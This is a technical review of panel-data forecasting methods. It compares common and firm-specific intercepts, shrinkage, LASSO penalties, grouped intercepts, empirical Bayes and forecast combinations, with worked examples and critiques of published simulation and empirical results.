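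Empirical Bayes had the lowest MSFE in every design with a lag coefficient of 0.2, but did badly in short, persistent panels. It takes its slopes from the fixed-effects regression, where Nickell bias reduced the estimated lag coefficient from its true value of 0.8 to about 0.38 with four periods. The fixed-effects intercepts help offset this bias in the forecast, and shrinking them undoes part of that offset. With 20 units, empirical Bayes had an MSFE of 1.465, against 1.368 for fixed effects and 1.208 for pooling. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by combining shrunken intercepts with an estimate of the lag coefficient that approaches the true value as N grows.

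The poor results for instruments can't all be explained by the variance of the estimates, as the paper tries to do. That explanation is plausible for short, persistent panels, where the estimates were very unstable. But with a lag coefficient of 0.2 and 24 periods, the Anderson–Hsiao estimate was typically within 0.02 of the truth, and its MSFE was still 2.00. You would expect this error from adding a predicted change to the last outcome, because the forecast error then includes noise from both the last period and the next. Recovering the intercepts from each unit's averages should have reduced the MSFE to about 1.04. The simulations therefore don't show that instrument-based slopes are bad for forecasting in longer panels.

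Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero also forecast the ratio of debt to assets for 679 US firms, using 1991–2010 for estimation and 2011–2024 for testing. The pooled, LASSO, ridge and elastic net forecasts all had a root mean squared error of 0.0749, compared with 0.0809 for empirical Bayes and 0.0821 for fixed effects. Separate intercepts therefore had an MSFE 20% higher than a common one, despite 20 years of data per firm. Persistence probably contributed, and the long test period may have too, because the intercepts used to forecast 2024 were estimated from data at least 14 years old.

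## Options between one intercept and N intercepts

At the break-even length, a common intercept and separate intercepts give equally good forecasts. Averaging the two forecasts halves the loss because their errors are unrelated and partly cancel. The pooled forecast leaves out how the firm differs from the others, while the fixed-effects forecast includes chance variation from the firm's history. All the methods below try to exploit this partial cancellation, and they differ mainly in what they assume about how the intercepts are distributed.

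### Moving every intercept part of the way

Take the model without predictors again, with enough firms to pin down the average intercept μ. The forecast for firm i is now

μ + w(ȳ_i − μ),

where w = 0 gives the pooled forecast and w = 1 the fixed-effects one. This forecast misses a share 1 − w of the firm's departure from the average and picks up a share w of the noise in ȳ_i. Averaged over firms, the excess MSFE is

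(1 − w)²σ_α² + w²σ²/T.

The derivative is zero when (1 − w)σ_α² = wσ²/T, so the best weight is

w = Tσ_α²/(Tσ_α² + σ²),

and the loss at that weight is

σ²σ_α²/(Tσ_α² + σ²).

Both expressions are simpler in terms of the break-even length T₀ = σ²/σ_α². The weight is T/(T + T₀) and the loss is σ²/(T + T₀). Shrinkage therefore reduces the loss as much as giving every firm T₀ extra quarters of its own data would. With σ² = 1 and σ_α² = 0.1, T₀ is ten quarters.

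| T | Weight on the firm's own average | Pooled loss | Fixed-effects loss | Shrinkage loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.020 |

With known variances, shrinkage has a lower loss than either extreme at every T. The gain over the better extreme is largest at break-even, where the total MSFE falls from 1.10 to 1.05. Pick and Timmermann give a general version of this result, in which the MSFE of the best combination equals w times that of the individual forecast. This can hold only for the part of the MSFE above the noise variance, because applying it to the whole MSFE would give 0.55 at break-even, below the noise variance of 1.

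The weight also increases with the length of the history. In the same panel, a firm with five quarters of data gets a weight of 0.33, and one with 40 gets 0.80. A new firm gets a weight of zero, so its forecast is the common average.

These figures are averages over firms, and shrinkage is not best for every firm. At T = 10 with normally distributed intercepts, it is the best of the three methods for about 48% of firms. Pooling is best for the 44% whose intercepts are closest to the average, and a separate intercept is best for the 8% whose intercepts are farthest from it.

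### Random effects and ridge

Econometricians call this forecast the best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP) from a random-effects model, which treats the intercepts as draws from a common distribution. With predictors, the forecaster shrinks the firm's average residual instead of its average outcome. In Pick and Timmermann's formula, the forecast is the common part, α̂ + x_i,T+1'β̂, plus σ_α²/(Tσ_α² + σ²) times the sum of the firm's T residuals. The added term equals w times the average residual.

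The slopes come from generalised least squares, which amounts to subtracting only a fraction 1 − √(1 − w) of each firm's averages before running the regression. At w = 0.5 the fraction is 29%, so the slopes also lie between the pooled and fixed-effects slopes. Predictors that never change, such as a firm's industry, stay in the regression.

Ridge gives the same weights by another route. If a_i is the firm's departure from μ, ridge minimises

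Σ_t (y_it − μ − a_i)² + k a_i²,

and the solution is a_i = (ȳ_i − μ)T/(T + k). The right penalty k is the break-even length T₀. An analyst who tunes k by cross-validation is therefore estimating the break-even length, whether or not she thinks of it that way. The tuning rule can tilt the answer. Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero use the "one-standard-error rule", which picks the heaviest penalty whose validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. That deliberately favours forecasts close to the pooled one.

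### When the variances are estimates

The noise variance is easy to estimate from the scatter of each firm's outcomes around its own average. The intercept variance is harder to estimate, because the variance of the estimated intercepts across firms includes the noise in those estimates and so averages σ_α² + σ²/T. Using this variance at T = 10 would give 0.2 instead of 0.1, which would make the weight 0.67 instead of 0.50 and the loss 0.056 instead of 0.050.

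That loss is small, but it grows as the intercepts become more alike. Even if every firm has the same intercept, the uncorrected formula puts a weight of one half on the firm's own average. At T = 10 this adds 0.025 to the expected squared error, whereas pooling would add nothing. The forecaster can correct the formula by first subtracting the estimated σ²/T from the variance of the estimated intercepts. If the result is negative, which can happen by chance, the forecaster should set it to zero and pool. Pick and Timmermann describe a similar correction for combination weights, with the weights held between 0 and 1, but their printed random-effects formula uses the uncorrected variance.

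With many firms, error in the estimated weight adds little to the loss. The increase equals the squared error in the weight times (σ_α² + σ²/T). For 200 firms and T = 10, the corrected estimate of σ_α² has a standard error of about 0.02, so the estimated weight typically lies between 0.44 and 0.55 and the error adds less than 0.001 to the loss. For 10 firms, the standard error is about 0.09, nearly as large as the variance itself, and the estimated weight could be almost anything. Even so, at break-even, any weight between 0 and 1 does at least as well as a weight of 0 or 1.

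If noise variances differ, each firm should have its own weight. In the earlier example, half the firms had a noise variance of 0.5 and half 1.5, and the best weights at T = 10 are 0.67 and 0.40 respectively. These weights lower the average loss from 0.050 to 0.047 if the forecaster knows the two variances. Errors in estimating 200 noise variances from ten quarters each could easily cancel that gain of 0.003. Giacomini and colleagues also set weights unit by unit, using each unit's own past. One of Pick and Timmermann's three versions of their weights minimises the largest amount by which the loss could exceed that of the best choice. This suits a forecaster who cares more about avoiding a bad mistake on one firm than about the average loss.

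### When the intercepts are related to the predictors

The random-effects model assumes that intercepts and predictors are unrelated. To see what happens when they are not, go back to the panel in which well-managed firms advertise more. The correlation is 0.7, 70% of the variance in advertising comes from lasting differences between firms, and the rest is independent from quarter to quarter. These are the losses for T = 10 and many firms:

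| Method | Excess MSFE |
|---|---|
| Fixed-effects | 0.100 |
| Pooled | 0.051 |
| Random effects, ignoring the correlation | 0.045 |
| Random effects, shrinking towards a line in average advertising | 0.025 |

The random-effects slope is biased here, but as with pooling, the bias helps the forecast. The loss is 0.045, slightly lower than the 0.050 without correlation. However, the advantage over pooling almost disappears.

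The last row uses a better shrinkage target. The analyst estimates the slope within firms, regresses the estimated intercepts on the firms' average advertising, and shrinks each intercept towards its fitted value on that line. Average advertising explains about two thirds of the intercept variance, so the remaining spread is only 0.033 and much more shrinkage is appropriate. Liu and colleagues use this idea, called correlated random effects, in their forecasts. It adds one coefficient per predictor and requires the relation between intercepts and predictors to still hold next quarter. When last quarter's earnings are a predictor, the slope estimate must also be free of Nickell bias.

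Pick and Timmermann mention a simpler safeguard by Huang and others, who average the random-effects and fixed-effects forecasts. The average is a compromise between the random-effects forecast, which is biased if the intercepts are correlated with the predictors, and the fixed-effects forecast, which is inefficient.

### LASSO penalties on the intercepts

Linear shrinkage moves every intercept by the same proportion, which is a poor fit if most firms are alike and a few are very different. The panel LASSO of Anders Kock, in *Oracle Inequalities for High-Dimensional Panel Data Models*, is designed for that case. It minimises

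Σ_i Σ_t (y_it − x_it'b − a_i)² + 2λ Σ_j |b_j| + 2μ_a Σ_i |a_i|,

with separate penalties λ and μ_a because NT observations bear on each slope but only T on each intercept. For given slopes, the solution soft-thresholds each firm's average residual by μ_a/T. Firms whose average residual is smaller than this get an intercept of exactly zero.

Kock's motivating example is a regression of workers' incomes, measured as deviations from the national mean. Ability may make no difference to the incomes of the many workers with average ability, in which case their intercepts would be zero. Only workers with unusually high or low ability would need nonzero intercepts.

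The table compares the two kinds of shrinkage on five firms with T = 10. The first column of numbers shows the estimated departure from the common level.

| Firm | Separate intercept | Linear shrinkage, w = 0.5 | LASSO, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

Noise gives these estimates a standard deviation of 0.32, so it could explain the first four but hardly the fifth. Linear shrinkage still halves the fifth estimate, while the LASSO reduces it by 0.3 and sets three of the others to zero.

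Whether the LASSO improves on linear shrinkage depends on the shape of the intercept distribution. Suppose σ² = 1, T = 10 and σ_α² = 0.1, so that pooled and separate intercepts both have a loss of 0.1 and linear shrinkage has a loss of 0.05. If the intercepts are normally distributed, the LASSO has a loss of 0.060 at its best threshold of 0.27. If instead 95% of firms have exactly the common intercept and the other 5% have intercepts 1.41 above or below it, the intercept variance is still 0.1, but the LASSO's loss falls to 0.020 at a threshold of 0.44. The loss from linear shrinkage stays at 0.05 because it depends only on the variance.

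A forecaster who uses a LASSO on the intercepts assumes that a few firms are exceptional. If that is right, the forecasts improve a lot, and if it is wrong, they get only a little worse, at least with a well-chosen threshold.

Sparse intercepts also change the theoretical bounds. With m non-zero intercepts and s useful slopes, light-tailed data and penalties just above the noise, Kock's bounds imply an average squared error of order

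[s log(p) + m log(N)]/(NT).

With 210 firms, 25 quarters, p = 100, ten non-zero slopes and ten non-zero intercepts, this is 0.019, of which the intercepts account for 0.010. Unpenalised intercepts would instead add σ²N/(NT), or 0.04 with σ² = 1, for a total of 0.049. Penalising the intercepts helps because their contribution grows with m, the number that are non-zero, rather than with N, so the advantage disappears if all 210 are non-zero.

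### Small intercepts and the value they shrink towards

Few economists would expect any firm's intercept to be exactly average. Kock and Tang therefore assume only "weak sparsity", which limits the total

|α_1|^ν + … + |α_N|^ν

for some ν between 0 and 1. With ν = 0.5, ten intercepts of 1 and 190 zeros add up to 10, and 200 intercepts of 0.1 add up to 63. The sums of squares rank the two cases the other way, at 10 and 2. Weak sparsity thus rewards concentration in a few firms, whereas linear shrinkage works best when the sum of squares is small.

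Kock and Tang allow the intercepts to be correlated with the predictors but assume a limit on the intercepts' overall size. They place this assumption between random and fixed effects, and argue that it becomes more plausible as the number of control variables rises, since less is left for the intercepts to explain.

Their objective has one tuning parameter, λ, and penalises slopes by λ and intercepts by λ/√N. Analysts can fit it with ordinary LASSO software by adding a dummy variable for each firm and setting the penalty weights. In a panel of 200 firms, a λ that shrinks the slopes of standardised, uncorrelated predictors by 0.02 shrinks the intercepts by √200 times as much, or 0.28. This ratio matches the difference in noise between the two kinds of estimate, but it doesn't depend on how much the intercepts really differ. A λ that suits the slopes can therefore shrink the intercepts far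 too much or too little. For forecasting, separate penalties are safer if there are enough data to tune both.

Neither objective has a common intercept, so both shrink the individual intercepts towards zero. This is harmless for incomes measured from the national mean, and in the simulations of Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero, where the true intercepts average zero. It is a serious mistake if average earnings are 3. With a threshold of 0.3, nearly every intercept would then fall by 0.3 and none would be zero, so there would be no pooling. The shrinkage would only add a squared bias of 0.09 to the 0.1 from estimating separate intercepts. Halving the intercepts by ridge would be worse, with a squared bias of about 2.25.

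The fix is to add an unpenalised common intercept and penalise each firm's departure from it. Under ridge, the common intercept is the average over firms, so a few extreme firms can shift it. Under the LASSO, a firm far beyond the threshold has no more influence on it than a firm just at the threshold.

### Groups of firms that share an intercept

A third option is to give each known group of firms its own intercept. The loss is then the intercept variance within groups plus a small estimation error. Suppose that 200 firms fall into ten industries of 20, and that differences between industries account for 60% of an intercept variance of 0.1. At T = 10, the loss with industry intercepts is 0.043, slightly less than the 0.050 from shrinking each firm's intercept towards the overall average. Shrinking each firm's intercept towards its industry's average reduces the loss to 0.032.

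Babii and colleagues group the intercepts this way in their price-earnings application, using the ten industries of the Fama–French classification, and note that the sparse-group LASSO suits grouped intercepts well. When the group part of the penalty is applied to an industry's departures from the common level, it shrinks them all by the same proportion or sets them all to zero. This amounts to linear shrinkage with a different weight for each industry, which helps when some industries are much more diverse than others. It does not by itself pull firms towards an industry average.

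Often no classification is available, or the official one has little to do with the outcome. Bonhomme and Manresa proposed a method in 2015 that finds the groups from the data. In its simplest form, with intercepts that stay constant over time, the analyst picks the number of groups and some starting values, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each firm to the group whose intercept fits its history best.
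2. Re-estimate the slopes and the group intercepts by least squares.

The procedure stops when no firm changes group. It can stop at a poor solution, so the analyst should repeat it from many starting points.

Short histories make the first step unreliable. With two equally large groups whose intercepts are 0.32 above and below the average (σ_α² = 0.1), noise puts about 16% of firms in the wrong group at T = 10. The loss is then 0.077, against 0.050 for linear shrinkage, even though the groups are real. At T = 40, only 2% of firms are in the wrong group, and the loss is 0.009, less than half the 0.020 for linear shrinkage. If there are no groups, the method still splits the firms into two, and its loss at T = 10 is 0.064, compared with zero for pooling.

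A LASSO-type alternative is the classifier-LASSO of Su, Shi and Phillips. As Wijnberg (2017), in *Optimizing Predictions in Heterogeneous Panels with Pooling Averaging*, sets it out, the penalty for each firm is the product of the distances between its coefficients and the centres of all the groups. For intercepts and two centres, it is proportional to

|a_i − g_1| × |a_i − g_2|.

The product is zero when the firm's intercept matches one of the centres, however far it is from the other. With centres at 0 and 1, an intercept of 0.1 has a penalty of 0.09 and one of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25, so the penalty pulls intercepts towards the nearer centre. The analyst must still choose the number of groups, usually with an information criterion, and luck in a short history distorts this method's estimates too.

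### A different group for each firm

Ordinary groups are symmetric: if firm A borrows data from firm B, then B borrows from A. Nibbering and Paap (2019), in *Panel Forecasting with Asymmetric Grouping*, drop this requirement. They show why with two units and no predictors. If unit 1 uses only its own data, its excess MSFE is σ_1²/T_1. If it pools with unit 2, the excess MSFE is

[T_2/(T_1 + T_2)]²(α_1 − α_2)² + (σ_1²T_1 + σ_2²T_2)/(T_1 + T_2)².

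Suppose a stable firm and a volatile firm each have ten quarters of data, with noise variances of 0.5 and 2 respectively, and the squared difference between their intercepts is 0.2. Pooling gives each firm a loss of 0.1125. Estimating the intercepts separately gives a loss of 0.05 for the stable firm and 0.2 for the volatile one. The volatile firm should therefore use data from both firms, while the stable firm should use only its own.

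For each firm, Nibbering and Paap consider every set of firms that includes it. They fit one regression to each set, predict each of the firm's own past observations with that observation left out, and keep the set with the lowest average squared error. They don't need to assume a number of groups. If the analyst demeans the data first, firms in a set can share slopes while each keeps its own intercept.

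The trouble is the number of sets. There are 512 per firm in a panel of ten and more than 500 trillion in a panel of 50. Nibbering and Paap offer two shortcuts:

- Integer programming, with approximate prediction errors, avoids trying every set. The approximation is good if all units have equally long histories and similar predictor covariances, but the computing time has no guaranteed limit.
- For very large panels, the analyst ranks the other firms by how well their coefficients predict this firm's history. She then tries only the closest one, the closest two and so on. This can miss sets in which one firm's bias would have offset another's.

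The method is a coarse form of shrinkage. Without predictors and with equally long histories, a set of k firms gives the firm's own average a weight of 1/k, so the possible weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and so on. The set is also selected using T observations from a single firm, and with hundreds of candidate sets, chance may strongly affect which one is selected. When all ten units in the simulations were identical, the method's excess error was nearly five times that of pooling. The theory also assumes strictly exogenous predictors, which excludes lagged outcomes.

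### Combining forecasts when slopes differ

So far the slopes have been common. If they differ as well, the obvious extension is to average the pooled forecast with the one from the firm's individual regression. Pesaran and colleagues derive the weight ω on the individual forecast that minimises the average MSFE in a large panel:

ω = (Δ − ψ/T)/(Δ + h/T − 2ψ/T).

As before, Δ is the pooled loss and h/T is the individual loss. The new term ψ measures how the errors of the two forecasts move together. When the predictors are strictly exogenous, ψ is zero and the weight is Δ/(Δ + h/T), the same form as the shrinkage weight for an intercept.

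With one predictor, Δ = 0.1 and h/T = 0.2, the individual forecast gets a weight of one third and the combination has a loss of 0.067, which is lower than that of either forecast alone. But if only the intercepts differ and T = 10, shrinking the intercepts alone has a loss of 0.050. The combination does worse because it also includes a noisy slope estimate for each firm, even though the firms share the same slope.

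A second combination averages the fixed-effects and individual forecasts. With strictly exogenous predictors, the weight on the individual forecast is

Δ_FE/(Δ_FE + h_β/T),

where h_β/T is the part of the individual loss that comes from the slopes. Both forecasts contain a freely estimated intercept, so the loss of σ²/T stays in full whatever the weight. This combination is useful when slopes differ and the series are fairly long. It does nothing for a forecaster whose main worry is noisy intercepts.

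All firms share one ω, so the analyst can estimate it from the whole panel. She must recompute it for every forecast period because Δ and h depend on the current values of the predictors. She also needs an individual regression for every firm, so she can't use this method in the 50-predictor example unless a LASSO first removes some of the predictors. The formulas do not cover predictors selected this way.

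Pesaran and colleagues estimate Δ by averaging the squared differences between the pooled and individual predictions. They state that this estimate is consistent with T fixed when the predictors are strictly exogenous, but the squared differences also contain the noise in the individual estimates. In a large panel their average is Δ + h/T, by the same logic as the bias formula of Pick and Timmermann, so the estimated weight is never below one half. In the example, the weight would be 0.6 instead of 0.33, and the loss 0.088 instead of 0.067. Subtracting the estimate of h/T from the average removes this bias.

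With lagged outcomes, the analyst must also estimate ψ. Estimating it from the regression residuals always gives zero, because least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the predictors by construction. Pesaran and colleagues therefore use the half-panel jackknife to estimate the bias in each firm's coefficients. Each half of the history must be long enough for its own regression, and the estimate is reliable only when T is large.

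### Empirical Bayes

A single weight cannot suit every coefficient if intercepts differ a lot and slopes only a little. Empirical Bayes shrinks the coefficients themselves. In the version that Pesaran and colleagues use, the estimate for firm i is

θ̂_i,EB = W_i θ̂_i + (I − W_i) θ̄, with W_i = (I + (σ_i²/T) Q_i⁻¹ Ω⁻¹)⁻¹.

The vector θ̂_i contains the firm's individually estimated intercept and slopes, θ̄ is the average of these vectors across all firms, and Ω is the covariance matrix of the true coefficients across firms. If the model has only an intercept, W_i is Tσ_α²/(Tσ_α² + σ²).

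Suppose σ² = 1, T = 20 and there is one centred predictor with variance 1. The intercept variance is 0.1, the slope variance is 0.01, and the two are unrelated. Empirical Bayes then puts a weight of 0.67 on the firm's own intercept and 0.17 on its own slope. When the predictor is one standard deviation from its mean, its loss is 0.042. The best single combination weight for both is 0.52, which gives a loss of 0.052.

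Those figures assume a known Ω. Pesaran and colleagues estimate it by the covariance of the θ̂_i, again without subtracting the noise. In the example, this raises the weight on the firm's own slope from 0.17 to 0.55 and the total loss from 0.042 to 0.051. A common slope with properly shrunk intercepts would have a loss of 0.043, so the uncorrected version can do worse than using a common slope when slopes hardly differ.

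The method needs more firms than coefficients, because otherwise the estimate of Ω has no inverse. Pesaran and colleagues state the condition as N > T. The derivation also assumes strictly exogenous predictors and uncorrelated heterogeneity. As T grows, the weights approach 1, so in long panels the forecasts are close to the individual ones. A fully Bayesian version also puts prior distributions on the variances. Pesaran and colleagues found its forecasts highly sensitive to those priors. In a timing exercise by Pick and Timmermann with 500 units and 20 periods, the Bayesian version took over 1,000 times as long as individual regressions.

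### Averaging over several ways to pool

An analyst can average many forecasts instead of combining just two. Wang, Zhang and Paap (2019) propose this in *To pool or not to pool* for panels with a long time dimension. As Wijnberg describes their method, each candidate is a regression that forces intercepts, slopes or both to be equal across some units. The final estimate is a weighted average of the candidates, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

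In the industry example, the best weighted average of three candidates puts about 0.07 on one common intercept, 0.64 on one intercept per industry and 0.29 on one per firm. Its loss is 0.032, the same as when each firm's intercept is shrunk towards its industry's.

The weights are chosen to minimize the Mallows criterion, which estimates the error on new data by adding a penalty for the number of effectively free parameters to the squared residuals. There are too many possible candidates to try them all, so Wang and colleagues cluster the individually estimated coefficients into a tree and cut it at different heights, which gives candidates with anywhere from one cluster to N. Both steps rely on the individual regressions, so the method is unreliable when T is barely above the number of coefficients. Nibbering and Paap add that the weights are the same for every unit, even though a volatile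 firm may need much more pooling than a stable one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best everywhere. Their estimator does better when heterogeneity is moderate. It stays robust when units are nearly identical, which favours pooling, or very different, which favours individual regressions.

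## What forecast comparisons have found

The break-even rule and the shrinkage weights depend on variances that a forecaster must estimate. Comparisons on real data show how much the choice of intercepts matters in practice, but few isolate the effect of that choice. Only two of the studies below compare a common intercept with freely estimated ones while keeping the slopes common in both models.

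### Price-earnings ratios

One is the price-earnings exercise of Babii and colleagues, with its 210 US firms. The target is the logarithm of the ratio, which they forecast in two ways. The direct way is to run the regressions on the ratio itself. The other is to split it into three parts:

log(P/E next quarter) = return − analysts' error + log(current price / analysts' earnings forecast).

The return is the log change in the share price, and the analysts' error is the log of actual earnings minus the log of the earnings they predicted. The last part is already known, so the regressions predict only the first two. The known part should also contain much of a firm's usual level, so a separate intercept for each firm should add less.

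The table shows MSFEs relative to the analysts' consensus forecast. The last two columns leave out Crown Castle International, the firm with by far the largest errors.

| Regression | Direct, 210 firms | Components, 210 firms | Direct, 209 firms | Components, 209 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.978 | 0.790 |
| Pooled | 0.894 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.768 |
| Fixed-effects | 0.814 | 0.793 | 0.782 | 0.767 |
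| Industry-grouped intercepts | 0.862 | 0.789 | – | – |

In the first column, separate intercepts lower the MSFE by 9% compared with a common one. Without Crown Castle, the common intercept has the lower MSFE, by 0.6%. In the component forecasts, the MSFEs of the two regressions differ by at most 0.4%, with or without the firm.

Crown Castle's effect can be estimated using the analysts' own MSFE, which was 1.305 for all firms and 1.275 without Crown Castle. If the other firms' forecasts are the same in both columns, Crown Castle's MSFE was about 38 with the common intercept and 15 with its own. Spread over 210 firms, that difference of 23 lowers the average MSFE by 0.11, slightly more than the 0.10 gap between the two regressions. Crown Castle therefore accounts for all of the gain from fixed effects, and forecasts for the other 209 firms were slightly worse on average with separate intercepts.

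(The same arithmetic gives Crown Castle a negative squared error in the individual regressions, which is impossible. Those regressions use no data from other firms, so leaving one out can't change the forecasts for the rest. At least one of the two direct figures for individual regressions must be wrong.)

The 9% is more than an artefact to a forecaster who is responsible for all 210 firms and cares about squared errors, because she has to forecast Crown Castle too. She could give that firm its own intercept without estimating 209 others. A LASSO penalty on the intercepts could do this, but the study did not try one. Even with its own intercept, Crown Castle's MSFE was about twice the analysts' MSFE of 8, so a better intercept would have solved only part of the problem.

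Babii and colleagues test each regression against the analysts' forecasts and a forecast that repeats the last ratio. They don't test the pooled and fixed-effects regressions against each other, so we can't tell whether the small differences that remain between them are due to chance.

### The case for industry intercepts

Babii and colleagues conclude that grouped fixed effects strike a better balance between heterogeneity and pooling, but the evidence is thin. In the component forecasts, grouped intercepts have a relative MSFE of 0.789, against 0.790 for the pooled regression. Both figures are rounded, so the true difference could be close to zero. A gap of 0.001 is about 0.0013 per firm in absolute terms, or 0.27 summed over the whole panel. Crown Castle's MSFE in these forecasts was about 12, so a change of just over 2% in its MSFE would be enough to produce that gap. The study has no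 results for grouped intercepts with Crown Castle excluded.

In the direct forecasts, grouped intercepts did better than a common one but worse than separate ones. That is what you would expect if the ranking depended mainly on how far each method let Crown Castle's intercept move. There is still good reason to use industry intercepts when industries differ, but this application doesn't show that they forecast better.

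Babii and colleagues also forecast earnings for 117 firms with gaps in their earnings data, using parameters estimated for firms in the same industry. The component forecasts had an MSFE 25% below the analysts', and the direct forecasts had one 12% below. Evidently, parameters from similar firms can replace a firm's own estimates when it has little usable history. The exercise didn't include a version with one common intercept, so we can't tell how much matching firms by industry contributed.

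The paper's simulations can't show which regression forecasts better either, because they use different artificial data for the two, but they do show that the choice of tuning rule matters. With 25 units and 50 periods, the fixed-effects regression had an MSFE of 1.198 when cross-validation chose the penalty and 1.304 when the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) did, which penalizes every non-zero parameter by the same amount. The 0.106 difference is about five times the 0.02 that separate intercepts should add at T = 50. For the pooled regression, using the BIC instead of cross-validation added 0.079. A comparison that tunes the two regressions by different rules could therefore easily rank them wrongly. Cross-validation isn't always better, though. In the direct forecasts with industry intercepts, the BIC gave 0.834 and cross-validation 0.862.

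### Simulations in which the slopes differ too

Pesaran and colleagues fit all their methods to the same artificial panels, so the results are directly comparable. Each panel has 100 units, with one lagged outcome and one other predictor, and the noise variance averages 1. In the first of three designs, only the intercepts differ across units, with a variance of 0.5. The second adds moderate differences in the slopes. In the third, the intercept variance is 1, and the coefficients on the lagged outcome span a range of width 1. Each figure is an average over 10,000 repetitions.

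These are the MSFEs relative to individual regressions when the predictors are one standard deviation from their means:

| What differs | T | Pooled | Fixed-effects | Random effects | Empirical Bayes | Pooled–individual combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | 20 | 0.744 | 0.752 | 0.733 | 0.804 | 0.806 |
| | 50 | 0.997 | 0.928 | 0.924 | 0.945 | 0.948 |
| | 100 | 1.065 | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.985 |
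| Slopes too, moderately | 20 | 0.867 | 0.949 | 0.910 | 0.849 | 0.832 |
| | 50 | 1.163 | 1.122 | 1.113 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| | 100 | 1.243 | 1.164 | 1.162 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Slopes too, strongly | 20 | 1.049 | 1.388 | 1.274 | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| | 50 | 1.455 | 1.540 | 1.504 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| | 100 | 1.572 | 1.540 | 1.529 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

When only the intercepts differ, random effects has the lowest MSFE at every length. It shrinks the intercepts and keeps the slopes common, which is the right model here. Its advantage over fixed effects is 2.5% at T = 20 and almost zero at T = 100, consistent with the shrinkage formula. Empirical Bayes and the combination do worse because they also allow for slope differences that don't exist.

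When the slopes differ across series, the pooled, fixed-effects and random-effects regressions are all worse than individual ones at T = 50 and beyond, by 11% to 57%. How the intercept is treated then matters little, because all three methods wrongly impose the same slopes on every series. Empirical Bayes and the combination stay below 1 throughout the table.

When slopes differ strongly across units, separate intercepts also need more periods of data to beat a common one. By T = 50, fixed effects forecasts better than pooling in the first two designs but still worse in the third, where its MSFE at T = 20 is 32% higher than that of pooling. This is probably because some units are very persistent. Such a unit can stay far above or below its long-run level for 20 periods, so its average over those periods is a poor estimate of that level. The fixed-effects regression applies a common slope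 that is too low for this unit, which pulls the forecast towards the misleading average.

Pesaran and colleagues also report results with the predictors exactly at their means. At T = 20, the pooled regression then has a relative MSFE of 0.864 when only the intercepts differ and 0.819 when the slopes differ strongly. Pooling does better when the units differ more because these runs set last period's outcome equal to the unit's true long-run mean. A forecast that repeated that outcome would have no avoidable error, and, as in the AR(1) example, the pooled forecast comes closer to repeating it the more the units differ. A real forecaster never has a last outcome that is free of noise, so these figures overstate the benefit of pooling.

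Two other variations had little effect. Results for 1,000 units were much like those for 100, in line with the rule that N does not affect the break-even length. Correlating the units' parameters with the predictor raised the pooled ratio in the first design from 0.744 to 0.764 at T = 20 and from 1.065 to 1.093 at T = 100. The correlation did not change the fixed-effects ratios, and it very slightly improved the pooled forecasts at the predictors' means. This is the pattern derived earlier for a biased slope.

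### House prices and consumer prices

Pesaran and colleagues then use two panels of observed data. The first contains quarterly changes in real house prices for 362 US metropolitan areas. The predictors are last quarter's price changes in the area itself, in other areas within 100 miles, in the region and in the country. The second contains monthly inflation for up to 187 categories of the US consumer price index. Its predictors are three lags of the category's own inflation, a common factor and two interest-rate spreads.

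Both exercises use a rolling window of the latest 60 periods for every regression. They produce 128 house-price forecasts per area, from 1991 to 2023, and up to 599 inflation forecasts per category, from 1973 to 2022. The table gives each method's average MSFE relative to individual regressions and the percentage of series for which it was the best or the worst method.

| Method | House prices: MSFE | Best (%) | Worst (%) | Consumer prices: MSFE | Best (%) | Worst (%) |
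|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1.000 | 0.8 | 56.9 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 43.9 |
| Pooled | 0.920 | 11.6 | 15.7 | 0.878 | 20.3 | 39.6 |
| Fixed-effects | 0.936 | 5.5 | 25.1 | 0.883 | 0.0 | 16.6 |
| Random effects | 0.924 | 10.8 | 0.3 | 0.880 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.901 | 18.5 | 0.3 | 0.892 | 39.0 | 0.0 |
| Pooled–individual combination | 0.920 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 0.930 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
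| Fixed-effects–individual combination | 0.937 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.935 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Combination with a weight for each series | 0.921 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 0.897 | 20.3 | 0.0 |

(The "best" column for house prices adds up to only 69%, presumably because methods left out of the table were best in the other areas.)

A common intercept beat separate intercepts in both panels, by 1.7% for house prices and 0.6% for consumer prices, with random effects in between. All three methods differed from individual regressions by much more, 6% to 12%, so sharing the slopes mattered far more than sharing the intercept.

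Shared slopes improved house-price forecasts on average, but not in ordinary quarters. When an area's forecast was close to its usual value, the pooled regression had an MSFE 16% higher than that of the individual regressions, and the fixed-effects regression had one 19% higher. The overall advantage of shared slopes must therefore come from other quarters, probably mostly those in which the predictors were far from normal, because a badly estimated slope causes the largest forecast errors then.

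For consumer prices, whether pooling or fixed effects forecasts better depends on the month. Fixed effects had an MSFE 2% lower than pooling when the forecast was near its usual value and 1% lower when it was about one standard deviation away. Pooling had the lower MSFE overall, so it must have done better in the months outside these two narrow bands. Those months also had larger errors. Individual regressions had an average MSFE of 15.5 over all months, compared with 10.5 and 11.3 in the two bands. An analyst who mainly needs good forecasts in normal months would have preferred fixed effects.

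### Better on average, worse for most series

For consumer prices, pooling lowered the average MSFE by 12% compared with individual regressions but made the forecasts worse for 56% of the categories. When Pesaran and colleagues tested each category separately, the pooled forecasts were significantly more accurate for 35 categories and significantly less accurate for 60. Yet their test for the panel as a whole strongly favoured pooling.

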